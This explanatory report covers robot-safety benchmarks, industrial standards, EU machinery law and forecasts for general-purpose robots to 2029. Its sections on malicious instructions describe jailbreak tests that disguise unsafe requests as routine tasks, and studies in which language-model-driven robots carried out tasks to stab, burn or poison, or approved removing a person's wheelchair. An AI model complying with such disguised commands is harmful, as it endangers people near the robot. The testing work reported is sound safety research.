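Google DeepMind's ASIMOV tests, named after the writer Isaac Asimov, whose fictional robots obey three laws, measure the semantic layer. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* introduced the first version in 2025. The developers used hospital injury reports and photographs of real places to generate undesirable situations, then checked whether a model's judgment of an action agreed with people's. They also had models write "constitutions", lists of rules in plain language, and amend them when a new case showed that a rule was too crude. The best of these constitutions raised agreement to 84.3%, higher than with no constitution or with rules written by people.

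The second version added images and videos of scenes turning from safe to unsafe. These test whether a model recognizes a danger and warns of it in time, such as before a pan tips over. The new version also covers constraints specific to a particular robot, such as the weight it can lift. The developers trained models to reason in writing about these constraints before answering, which improved their scores and lets engineers read why a model allowed an action.

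ASIMOV-Agentic, released in July 2026, tests a planner that directs a VLA. Parada says the planner must refuse unsafe calls to the VLA, predict whether a task is possible and ask for human help when it is unsure. Suppose someone asks a robot to throw out the old medicine, and the cabinet holds two bottles with unreadable labels. The planner should ask which bottle the person means rather than throw out both or refuse the whole job. Hansen and Xu report that ER 2 did better than its predecessor and other frontier models on two other tests, which cover following safety instructions and detecting people nearby.

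A planner that refused every request would never approve an unsafe one, so a useful test also needs safe requests that the planner should accept. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) focuses on the opposite fault, agreeing too readily. It gives models a picture and an instruction, such as to pick up a red mug when there is no red mug on the table. In one version of the test, the prompt describes abstaining as "a valid and expected robot behavior" and gives examples. A robot that goes ahead anyway may pick up the nearest similar object, as some VLAs did in LIBERO-PRO when the salad dressing was missing.

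### Malicious instructions

On November 10, 2026, Google DeepMind released ASIMOV-Jailbreak, which tests deliberate attempts to misuse a robot. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026) says the test uses instructions that present unsafe requests as routine tasks. The company reported the same day that Gemini 4 Argon resisted 99.5% of such attempts and ER 2 resisted 82%. EconoTimes notes that the company did not identify the 99.5% as an ASIMOV-Jailbreak score.

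If the two figures come from the same test, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 18% to 0.5%, a 36-fold reduction. If attempts were independent, an attacker who could keep trying would still have an even chance of at least one success after 139 attempts, so a robot's owner would want it to lock or raise an alarm after the first few. The result is for a general-purpose model, not Gemini Robotics 2.5.

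Trials on real robots have gone worse. In September 2026 the group Robocurve published RoboHarm, in which GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and the VLA MolmoAct2 controlled two-armed robots and were given five deliberately hazardous tasks. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) counts 22 explicit refusals in 300 trials, 20 of them from one model on one task. If the trials were split equally among the 15 pairings of model and task, that model refused that task in all 20 of its trials, and the other 280 trials produced two refusals.

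A clumsy robot that doesn't refuse a harmful task may still fail at it, just as it fails at housework. That protection will weaken as robots improve. A VLA may also have no way to decline in words. Popular AI concludes that refusals help but are a weak safety boundary, and that the machine itself needs limits.

An earlier study, first published in 2024, tested language models on everyday situations, such as helping in a kitchen or assisting an older adult. Its harmful tasks drew on FBI reports of abuse involving technology, such as stalking with hidden trackers. King's College London's *Robots powered by popular AI models risk encouraging discrimination and violence* reports that every model approved at least one command that could cause serious harm, and that most accepted an instruction to take away a person's wheelchair or cane. Lindahl (2025), writing for Carnegie Mellon University, adds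 that the researchers want independent safety certification like that in aviation or medicine. The models tested are several generations old, but the RoboHarm results suggest that newer models have the same problem.

### Working near obstacles and people

Most accidents happen without a malicious instruction. GPT-6 Astra, for example, knocked over a shelf while exchanging fruit and vegetables. Google DeepMind reports that Gemini Robotics 2.5 improved the rate of safe task completion over the earlier version by 33% around obstacles and 43% near people.

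These gains limit how well the earlier version can have done. Since a rate cannot exceed 100%, one that rose by 43% must have started at 70% or below, and one that rose by 33% at 75% or below. If the gains are in percentage points, the limits are 57% and 67%. Either way, the earlier model failed to safely complete at least 30% of the tasks near people. Some of those failures may have been harmless, such as a robot that stopped and never resumed, while others may have been collisions. The proportion of each matters more to someone in the room than the total number of failures.

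### Injuries on record

*Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) found 41 deaths, most caused by a stationary robot that struck a worker while moving under its own power. Many happened during maintenance, when people go inside the safety fence. These were conventional robots, which mostly followed fixed programs.

The best-documented injury involving a robot with learned perception comes from driving. In October 2023 a car with a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car pulled over to the kerb, dragging her about 6 metres. Pulling over is a sensible safety response to many minor collisions, but here it caused part of the harm because the car did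 not detect that the woman was underneath.

Much of the public evidence on humanoid safety consists of videos and legal claims. In November 2025 Robert Gruendel, Figure's former head of product safety, sued the company, alleging that it had dismissed him after he warned that its robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull. His complaint describes a malfunctioning robot that cut a gash in a steel refrigerator door but injured no one. Figure denied the allegations and said it had dismissed him for poor performance.

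A lack of reported injuries would be weak evidence of safety. American private employers record about 2.4 injuries or illnesses per 100 full-time workers a year, or about one per 83,000 hours of work. To show with 95% confidence that humanoids injure people less often than that, a company's robots would have to work about 250,000 hours without injuring anyone. Figure's robots worked about 1,250 hours in their 11 months at BMW.

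### Standards and the EU's machinery law

The main standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, which the International Organization for Standardization revised in 2025. The first part covers the robot and the second covers its installation. The new edition includes the earlier guidance on sharing space with people, and it classes applications, rather than robots, as safe or unsafe for shared spaces. A slow, soft arm may still be dangerous if it holds a blade, so the installer has to assess the tool, workpiece, layout and task together.

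Assessing a task in advance is difficult for a general-purpose robot, because its appeal is that its owner can ask for something new every day. ISO 13482, a separate standard for personal care robots, is closer to home use, but it was published in 2014, before large models could take open-ended instructions.

Neither standard fully covers robots that fall when they lose power. A working group is preparing ISO 25785-1 for industrial mobile robots that must balance actively, on legs or wheels. Until it is finished, manufacturers have no agreed test of whether a humanoid is stable enough to work next to someone, and many keep their humanoids in areas that people do not enter. The standard will not cover robots used in homes.

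Standards of this kind are voluntary unless a law or contract refers to them. The United States does not require industrial robots to pass an approval procedure before sale, and leaves much of the responsibility with employers. The European Union sets legal requirements, and its new Machinery Regulation replaces a 2006 directive on January 20, 2027.

The first concerns safety functions that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". An independent body must assess these, while makers of many other machines can do their own assessments. It is debatable whether the phrase covers a network that developers train once and then freeze. Manufacturers can avoid the question by using a conventional scanner and controller for the safety functions, so the law gives them a reason not to use large models there.

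Under the second provision, machines with such behaviour that are designed to work with some autonomy must not act beyond their defined task and movement space. The task is easy to define for a robot that sorts brackets. For a robot meant to do any chore, the manufacturer would have to write a definition broad enough to be useful but specific enough for an inspector to check. Household appliances fall under other EU laws, and a home humanoid could arguably count as an appliance, so its legal position is less clear than a factory robot's.

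### Certifying a model that keeps changing

A certificate applies to a particular design, but the models that control robots change every few months. Under the Machinery Regulation, a software update can count as a substantial modification if the manufacturer did not plan for it and it creates a new hazard or increases a risk enough to require new protective measures. Whoever makes such a change takes on the manufacturer's duties and must have the machine reassessed. A manufacturer can plan for updates in the original assessment, but it is hard to describe in advance what a retrained network will do differently.

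Testing every version thoroughly enough is not practical either. ISO 13849, a standard for the safety-related parts of control systems, grades them by how often they fail dangerously. Level d, which is common for industrial robots, allows fewer than one such failure in a million hours. A company would need about 3 million hours without a dangerous failure to demonstrate this by testing alone. A thousand robots running day and night would take about four months to log those hours, and Google DeepMind replaced Gemini Robotics 2 in little more than three. Engineers calculate the rate for ordinary safety circuits from the known failure rates of the components, but they have no comparable method for a network with billions of parameters.

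Safety engineers therefore prefer to separate the safety limits from the large model's control of movement. A small, fixed controller limits speed, force and distance, and the large model can direct any movement within those limits. Developers can then update the model without changing the certified controller. Google DeepMind's layers allow this arrangement, though the company also expects better models to contribute to safety. *Google's new Gemini Robotics 2 platform allows for 'intelligent whole-body control'* (Bonk, 2026) quotes Parada as saying that safety is "even more pressing" for robots.

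The arrangement suits arms and wheeled robots better than humanoids, which also rely on their balance controller to keep people safe. Rodney Brooks advises people to stay at least 3 metres away from a full-size walking humanoid. He expects no such robot to be certified to work among people until someone designs a much safer way to walk on two legs. Some makers reduce the hazard by making the robot lighter and softer. 1X's NEO has a soft covering and weighs about 30 kilograms, so its fall would release less than half the energy of the 70-kilogram robot's fall from the same height.

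A certified controller also can't detect every hazard. It can stop an arm from hitting a child at full speed, but handing the child a cup of hot coffee doesn't break any limit on force, speed or distance. Only the model can detect that danger, and no existing standard specifies how reliably it must do so.

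## Forecasts for robots up to the end of 2029

Most published forecasts of when general-purpose robots will arrive come from people who build them, invest in them or sell parts for them, and many have no clear test. In January 2025 Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, said the "ChatGPT moment" for robotics was around the corner. A year later he called it "nearly here", as Goldman (2026) recounts in *A year ago, Nvidia’s Jensen Huang said the ‘ChatGPT moment’ for robotics*. Neither statement can be proved wrong, because Huang gave no date and didn't say what would count as the moment. Nvidia sells the processors that train and run many robot models, so it gains if customers expect the moment to come soon.

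### Conversation and factory work

Forecasters seldom give a date for a robot that can talk about what it sees and hears, probably because much of this already works. Rodney Brooks came close in 2018, when he predicted conversational software that keeps track of a long context and doesn't fall into obvious patterns. *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* lists his dates as 2023 at the earliest for a laboratory version and 2025 for products. Assistants based on language models were in wide use by then. A separate forecast of how well a robot can follow speech over the noise of a television and its own motors would need to set an error rate and a maximum delay.

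There are more dated forecasts for factory work. In March 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters that humanoids "wandering around" were a few years away, "not five", which means before March 2030. He expected factories to use them first because the tasks there are specific and the surroundings controlled, according to Fidelity's *Nvidia CEO*. In April 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told the American television programme 60 Minutes that robotics would have a breakthrough within a couple of years, with demonstrations of robots starting to do useful things. The bracket-sorting trial at Mercedes-Benz arguably fulfils this forecast already, though "useful" is an easy standard to meet.

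Elon Musk told investors in October 2026 that Tesla should start delivering Optimus to other companies around the end of 2027, beginning with industrial jobs that are dangerous, repetitive or run around the clock. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*, reports that Tesla has installed most of a production line designed for a million robots a year, or about 20,000 a week. Musk said that reaching this rate would take at least a year. Tesla would then make more robots in a week than the number of humanoids Omdia estimates were shipped worldwide in 2025.

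Tesla has not published its current Optimus output or orders, and large-scale sales are unlikely in 2027, according to 易's *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* (2026). On December 3 Musk told shareholders to expect a useful Optimus, made at scale, around the fourth quarter of 2027. Modern Robotics' *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026) classes nearly everything announced at the meeting as a target. Musk also has a personal interest, because delivering a million robots is one of the milestones in his pay package.

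Brett Adcock, Figure's chief executive, said in early 2025 that he saw a path to shipping 100,000 robots over the next four years. Figure's plant can build up to 12,000 a year, so the company would need several times that capacity to ship that many by early 2029.

China's government has set the nearest deadline, the end of 2026. In June 2026 its industry ministry and the commission that supervises state-owned companies called for key humanoid products to be in regular use in a number of typical settings by then. Beijing also wants more than 100 high-value applications and 10,000 robots deployed by the same date, the South China Morning Post reports. Provincial governments and large state firms must each open a quota of workplaces to robots and copy solutions that prove successful. According to *real-world training drive targets mass robot deployment*, the programme is meant to supply data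 from real work and proof that the robots are worth buying, both of which the industry lacks.

The number is modest, since the three largest Chinese suppliers shipped about 10,000 humanoids in 2025. Quotas make the number easier to reach, but they also make it weaker evidence that the robots are worth their cost, because a state firm with a quota may keep robots that cost more than they save.

MERICS (2026), a German institute that studies China, notes that the Chinese government's plan for 2026 to 2030 prioritises embodied AI, meaning AI that acts through a physical body. China has not set a numerical target for the longer term. Six Degrees of Robotics' *China Just Made Physical AI the Center of Its Economy* quotes a passage of the plan on "training grounds" for robots and on models with a "big brain" and a "small brain", which resemble the slow planner and fast controller of today's layered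 robots. China has many factories in which to try these models. International Federation of Robotics' *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026) puts the country's share of the world's new industrial robots at 54%.

### Household chores with human help

In a September 2025 interview with Patel, *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*, Physical Intelligence co-founder Sergey Levine hoped that within one or two years a robot would do a job people wanted done, and do it well enough for real use. By 2026, Ultra's packing robots and Weave's laundry robots, both running on his company's models, had met this standard, though they worked outside the home and had help from remote staff. Levine expected people to stay involved. He compared robots to coding assistants, which at first completed a few lines of code and took on larger jobs as programmers came to trust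 them.

Users of the forecasting site Metaculus estimate the chance that a general-purpose robot able to learn new tasks from video will sell for less than $20,000 before 2030. Their estimate was 45% in October 2025, as a related page on Metaculus (2024) shows, and had risen to 74% by July 2026. The price is easy to meet, since Unitree's G1 cost about $16,000 at its launch, but it is harder to decide what counts as general-purpose. Metaculus lists uncertainty about the criteria among the factors that make a "yes" more likely, so part of the 74% may reflect a lenient reading of the question. A cheap robot that learns a task from video could still need a person nearby.

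The boldest forecast for homes is that 10% of American households will have humanoid robots by 2030. Brooks (2026) attributes it to the head of a humanoid company, whom he doesn't name, in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*. That would be about 13 million robots, a thousand times the number shipped worldwide in 2025, so sales would have to roughly quadruple every year for five years. For comparison, Brooks notes that launches of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket grew by 38% a year for eight years, which he considers very fast for a complex technology.

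Bank of America has a lower forecast, with annual shipments of humanoids rising from 90,000 in 2026 to 1.2 million by 2030, according to Fortune (2026). If shipments grew by the same percentage each year, they would total about 1.2 million from 2026 to the end of 2029. Metaculus users gave a higher estimate in October 2025, of 3.47 million sales. Sales are a poor measure of ability, since many humanoids are now in research laboratories.

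### Unsupervised work in any home

Levine's second forecast was for a robot that runs a household on its own for six months or a year. The owner would tell it once that dinner is at six, that the laundry has to be ready on Saturday and that it should ask on Mondays what to buy. Levine was reluctant to give a date and settled on five years as "a good median" only after Patel pressed him with ever narrower ranges. Five years from the interview is September 2030, so his median implies a somewhat less than even chance of success by the end of 2029. A robot would also have to start a six-month trial by the middle of 2029 to finish in time.

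A prediction market gave almost the same odds. In December 2025 the question *Will a reliable and general household robot be developed before January 1st, 2030?* stood at 49%. A yes requires only that someone has developed such a robot, so a convincing prototype might be enough. The figure is a year old and predates both Gemini Robotics 2.5 and the experiments with GPT-6 Astra.

Brooks has set dates for a much simpler ability, navigating almost any American home with its steps, clutter and narrow gaps. In 2018 he predicted a laboratory demonstration no earlier than 2026, an expensive product no earlier than 2030 and an affordable one no earlier than 2035. By mid-2026 he had seen no such demonstration and thought that even these dates might be too early. He says today's demonstrations take place in tidy rooms with wide paths and nobody else around. He also expects robots that help older people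 wash or get out of bed to arrive long after 2028, the earliest date he originally gave.

Brooks knows the market, since his former company, iRobot, has put 55 million cleaning robots into homes. He also has a commercial interest, because his current company, Robust AI, makes wheeled robots for warehouses and factories, not humanoids.

Neither Levine, the optimist, nor Brooks, the sceptic, thinks people will probably be able to buy a robot that keeps house on its own by the end of 2029. They disagree about the following decade. Levine's median forecast for such a robot is 2030, while Brooks doesn't expect even an affordable robot that can navigate a home before 2035.

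### Human-level hands

Forecasts differ most on hand skills. At the CES technology fair in January 2026, Huang said humanoids would reach human-level ability "this year". But in the same session he called fine motor skills extremely hard, because the motors are difficult to build and robots lack touch. TechSpot (2026) reports that he expected walking to improve first, then large movements and grasping, and fine dexterity last.

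Musk agrees that the hand is the main hardware problem. Robot fingers have to be soft enough to handle delicate objects but tough enough to survive constant wear, and unlike skin they don't heal. Musk expects Tesla to solve this, along with the robot's durability and its AI, around the end of 2027. Brooks predicts that the dexterity of robots in actual use will remain "pathetic" compared with human hands beyond 2036. He has long argued that robots need far more data on touch.

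These dates run from 2026 to after 2036, although all three men agree that hands are among the hardest parts. The dates differ partly because there is no common measure of how good a hand is. Brooks accepts that robot hands may improve markedly in the next ten years and still be pathetic by his standard, while Musk needs only a hand good enough for the first industrial customers. Forecasts that specified success rates and times, such as screwing in a light bulb as fast as a person in 99% of attempts, would leave less room for disagreement.

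### How earlier forecasts turned out

Several earlier forecasts have now reached their target dates. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* is the source of the oldest in the table below, which Grace and colleagues obtained in a 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers. For the 2017 row, Brooks collected 20 forecasts by executives.

| Forecast | Made | Expected | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee (researchers' median) | 2016 | About 2022 | Not shown by late 2026 |
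| Self-driving cars (20 forecasts by executives) | 2017 | 18 of them by 2025 | None met by January 2026 |
| Driverless taxis that pick up and drop off anywhere in part of a major city (Brooks) | 2018 | 2032 at the earliest | Similar service in San Francisco in 2024 |
| Optimus on sale to other companies (Musk) | April 2024 | Possibly by the end of 2025 | Now expected around the end of 2027 |
| Several thousand Optimus robots doing useful work (Musk) | January 2025 | End of 2025 | No material use in January 2026 |
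| 500 Tesla robotaxis in Austin (Musk) | October 2025 | End of 2025 | Target cut in November to about 60 |
| Humanoids with human-level ability (Huang) | January 2026 | End of 2026 | Far off in early December 2026 |

Company heads have mostly forecast dates that were too early. Between April 2024 and October 2026, a period of 30 months, the expected start of outside sales of Tesla's Optimus slipped by 24 months, so the remaining wait shrank only from about 20 months to 14. If the date kept slipping at the same rate, sales would begin around the middle of 2032. This projection is crude, but it shows why a date from Tesla needs a wide margin. A smaller test will come sooner, because in October Musk promised that a video would follow within a month or two, showing Optimus doing tasks that nobody had programmed in advance.

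Sceptics have also made mistakes. By his own count, Brooks was eight years too pessimistic about driverless taxis. He rightly says that Waymo's cars still get advice from remote staff and so aren't what the industry promised. But with one such worker for every 43 cars, the service is much closer to that promise than to an ordinary taxi.

In January 2026 he also wrote that Tesla's taxi without a steering wheel was years from realistic deployment. Tesla began using it in its Austin service on September 3, according to *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华”* (苏, 2026). Tesla's robotaxi operation is still small. Its cars had covered nearly 3.2 million driverless kilometres by the end of September, while Waymo's had covered more than 60 times as much by a year earlier.

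Brooks thinks his forecasts have held up well and were, on the whole, slightly too optimistic. But his method favours him, because most of his forecasts name the earliest year in which something could happen, so they are right even if it happens late or never. The executives named deadlines, so their forecasts could be wrong if something happened just a year late. A fair comparison would need a median date from both.

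State of AI, an annual review of the field, had predicted that investment in humanoids would cool. Instead, Figure's valuation rose from $2.6 billion to $39 billion in 19 months. State of AI concluded that it had paid too much attention to whether the product was ready for customers and too little to how much the story appealed to investors. Investment can speed up the development of robots by paying for data and factories, but it doesn't show that the robots work.

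Expert panels have underestimated how soon AI would do digital work. The researchers who expected robots to fold laundry by about 2022 also expected AI to take until about 2026 to write a good high-school essay, which chatbots could do by 2023. In a large Forecasting Research Institute panel published in November 2025, the median expert saw a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040 (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). Less than a year later, in September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, that its AI agents had found in 88 hours, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?*.

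The same panel generally predicted much less progress than the heads of AI laboratories did. Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the variation in the answers came from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty, so the panel's median hides a wide range. Experts have also erred in opposite directions on software and on laundry, so there is no simple way to correct their forecasts for robots, which depend on both software and hardware.

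### The argument that AI will speed up robotics

The first main argument about speed is that AI's progress in digital work could accelerate robotics. Developing a robot model involves writing code, designing networks, building simulations and sorting recordings, and general-purpose models can increasingly do all of this. They are also getting better at controlling robots directly. If experts in 2025 underestimated how fast AI would advance in mathematics, robot forecasts from that year may not account for the same acceleration.

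Patel asked Levine why robots would get from an impressive demonstration to a product faster than self-driving cars did. Levine answered that the networks of 2009, when Google began its self-driving project, could not reliably interpret unfamiliar scenes. He added that language models now supply common sense, such as an idea of what might happen on a floor marked as slippery, and that a robot that folds something badly can usually try again and learn from the error.

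A working fleet would also produce its own training data, an effect Levine calls a flywheel. Tesla plans to build 10,000 to 20,000 robots and have them practise tasks in what it calls the Optimus Academy. If 10,000 robots recorded ten hours a day each, they would collect 100,000 hours daily, as much as all the gripper recordings used for *Xiaomi-Robotics-1*. Robot hardware is also getting cheaper. Levine paid about $30,000 for each robot arm when he started his laboratory at Berkeley, and his company now pays about $3,000. He expects better AI to lower the cost further, because a robot that corrects its movements by sight can use less precise parts.

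### The argument that physical work sets the pace

The opposing argument is that faster coding helps only with the part of the job that consists of coding. Suppose 40% of the time needed for a new robot model goes into code and analysis, and 60% into collecting data and testing robots. If AI makes the first part s times as fast, the overall gain is

speed-up = 1 / (0.6 + 0.4/s)

With s = 10, the project runs about 1.6 times as fast. Even instant coding would make it no more than 1.7 times as fast. If AI also halved the time spent on physical work, by choosing better experiments or replacing some of them with simulation, the project would run almost three times as fast. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how much physical work AI can remove. Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Robotics* (2026) supports the slower view because it ties the speed of progress to the supply of high-quality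 training data and to combining models, simulation and knowledge of the physical world. Ken Goldberg's estimate of a 100,000-year data gap is an extreme version of the same concern.

Some physical tests can run in parallel, so a hundred robots can make 3,000 attempts at a task in an afternoon. Durability is harder to test quickly. Musk said that Optimus must not wear out after a month of use. To find out whether a hand lasts a year, a company has to wait a year, or run the hand harder than normal and hope that it wears in the same way. If the gears fail after eight months, engineers have to change the design and start again.

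Manufacturing adds another delay. Optimus has about 10,000 parts, and the one in shortest supply limits how many robots Tesla can build. If each part independently had a 99.99% chance of arriving on time, the chance of all of them arriving on time would be only 37%. AI can help redesign a part or find another supplier, but someone still has to make the tools and build the factory.

In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, the journalist Timothy Lee expects 10 to 20 years to pass between a working prototype with a person's physical abilities and 100 million or a billion affordable, easily repaired robots. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, objects that companies already make humanoids by the thousands or tens of thousands, though she agrees that these aren't very useful yet. If factories grow while the software is still improving, Lee's 10 to 20 years may already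 have begun.

Lee's estimate is less pessimistic than it sounds. To go from 20,000 robots to 100 million in 20 years, the number would have to grow by about 53% a year, which is faster than Falcon 9 launches grew. To get there in ten years, it would have to more than double every year.

The professional forecasters quoted in Metaculus' *Laborers and Movers*, a set of forecasts for manual jobs up to 2035, also disagree. One expects effects on these jobs soon, while another considers humanoids still experimental because of their high cost, low speed and limited dexterity. A third points out that replacing 7 million workers would take very many robots, however capable they are. Building one robot for each of those workers would take almost six years at the rate of 1.2 million a year that Bank of America forecasts for 2030.
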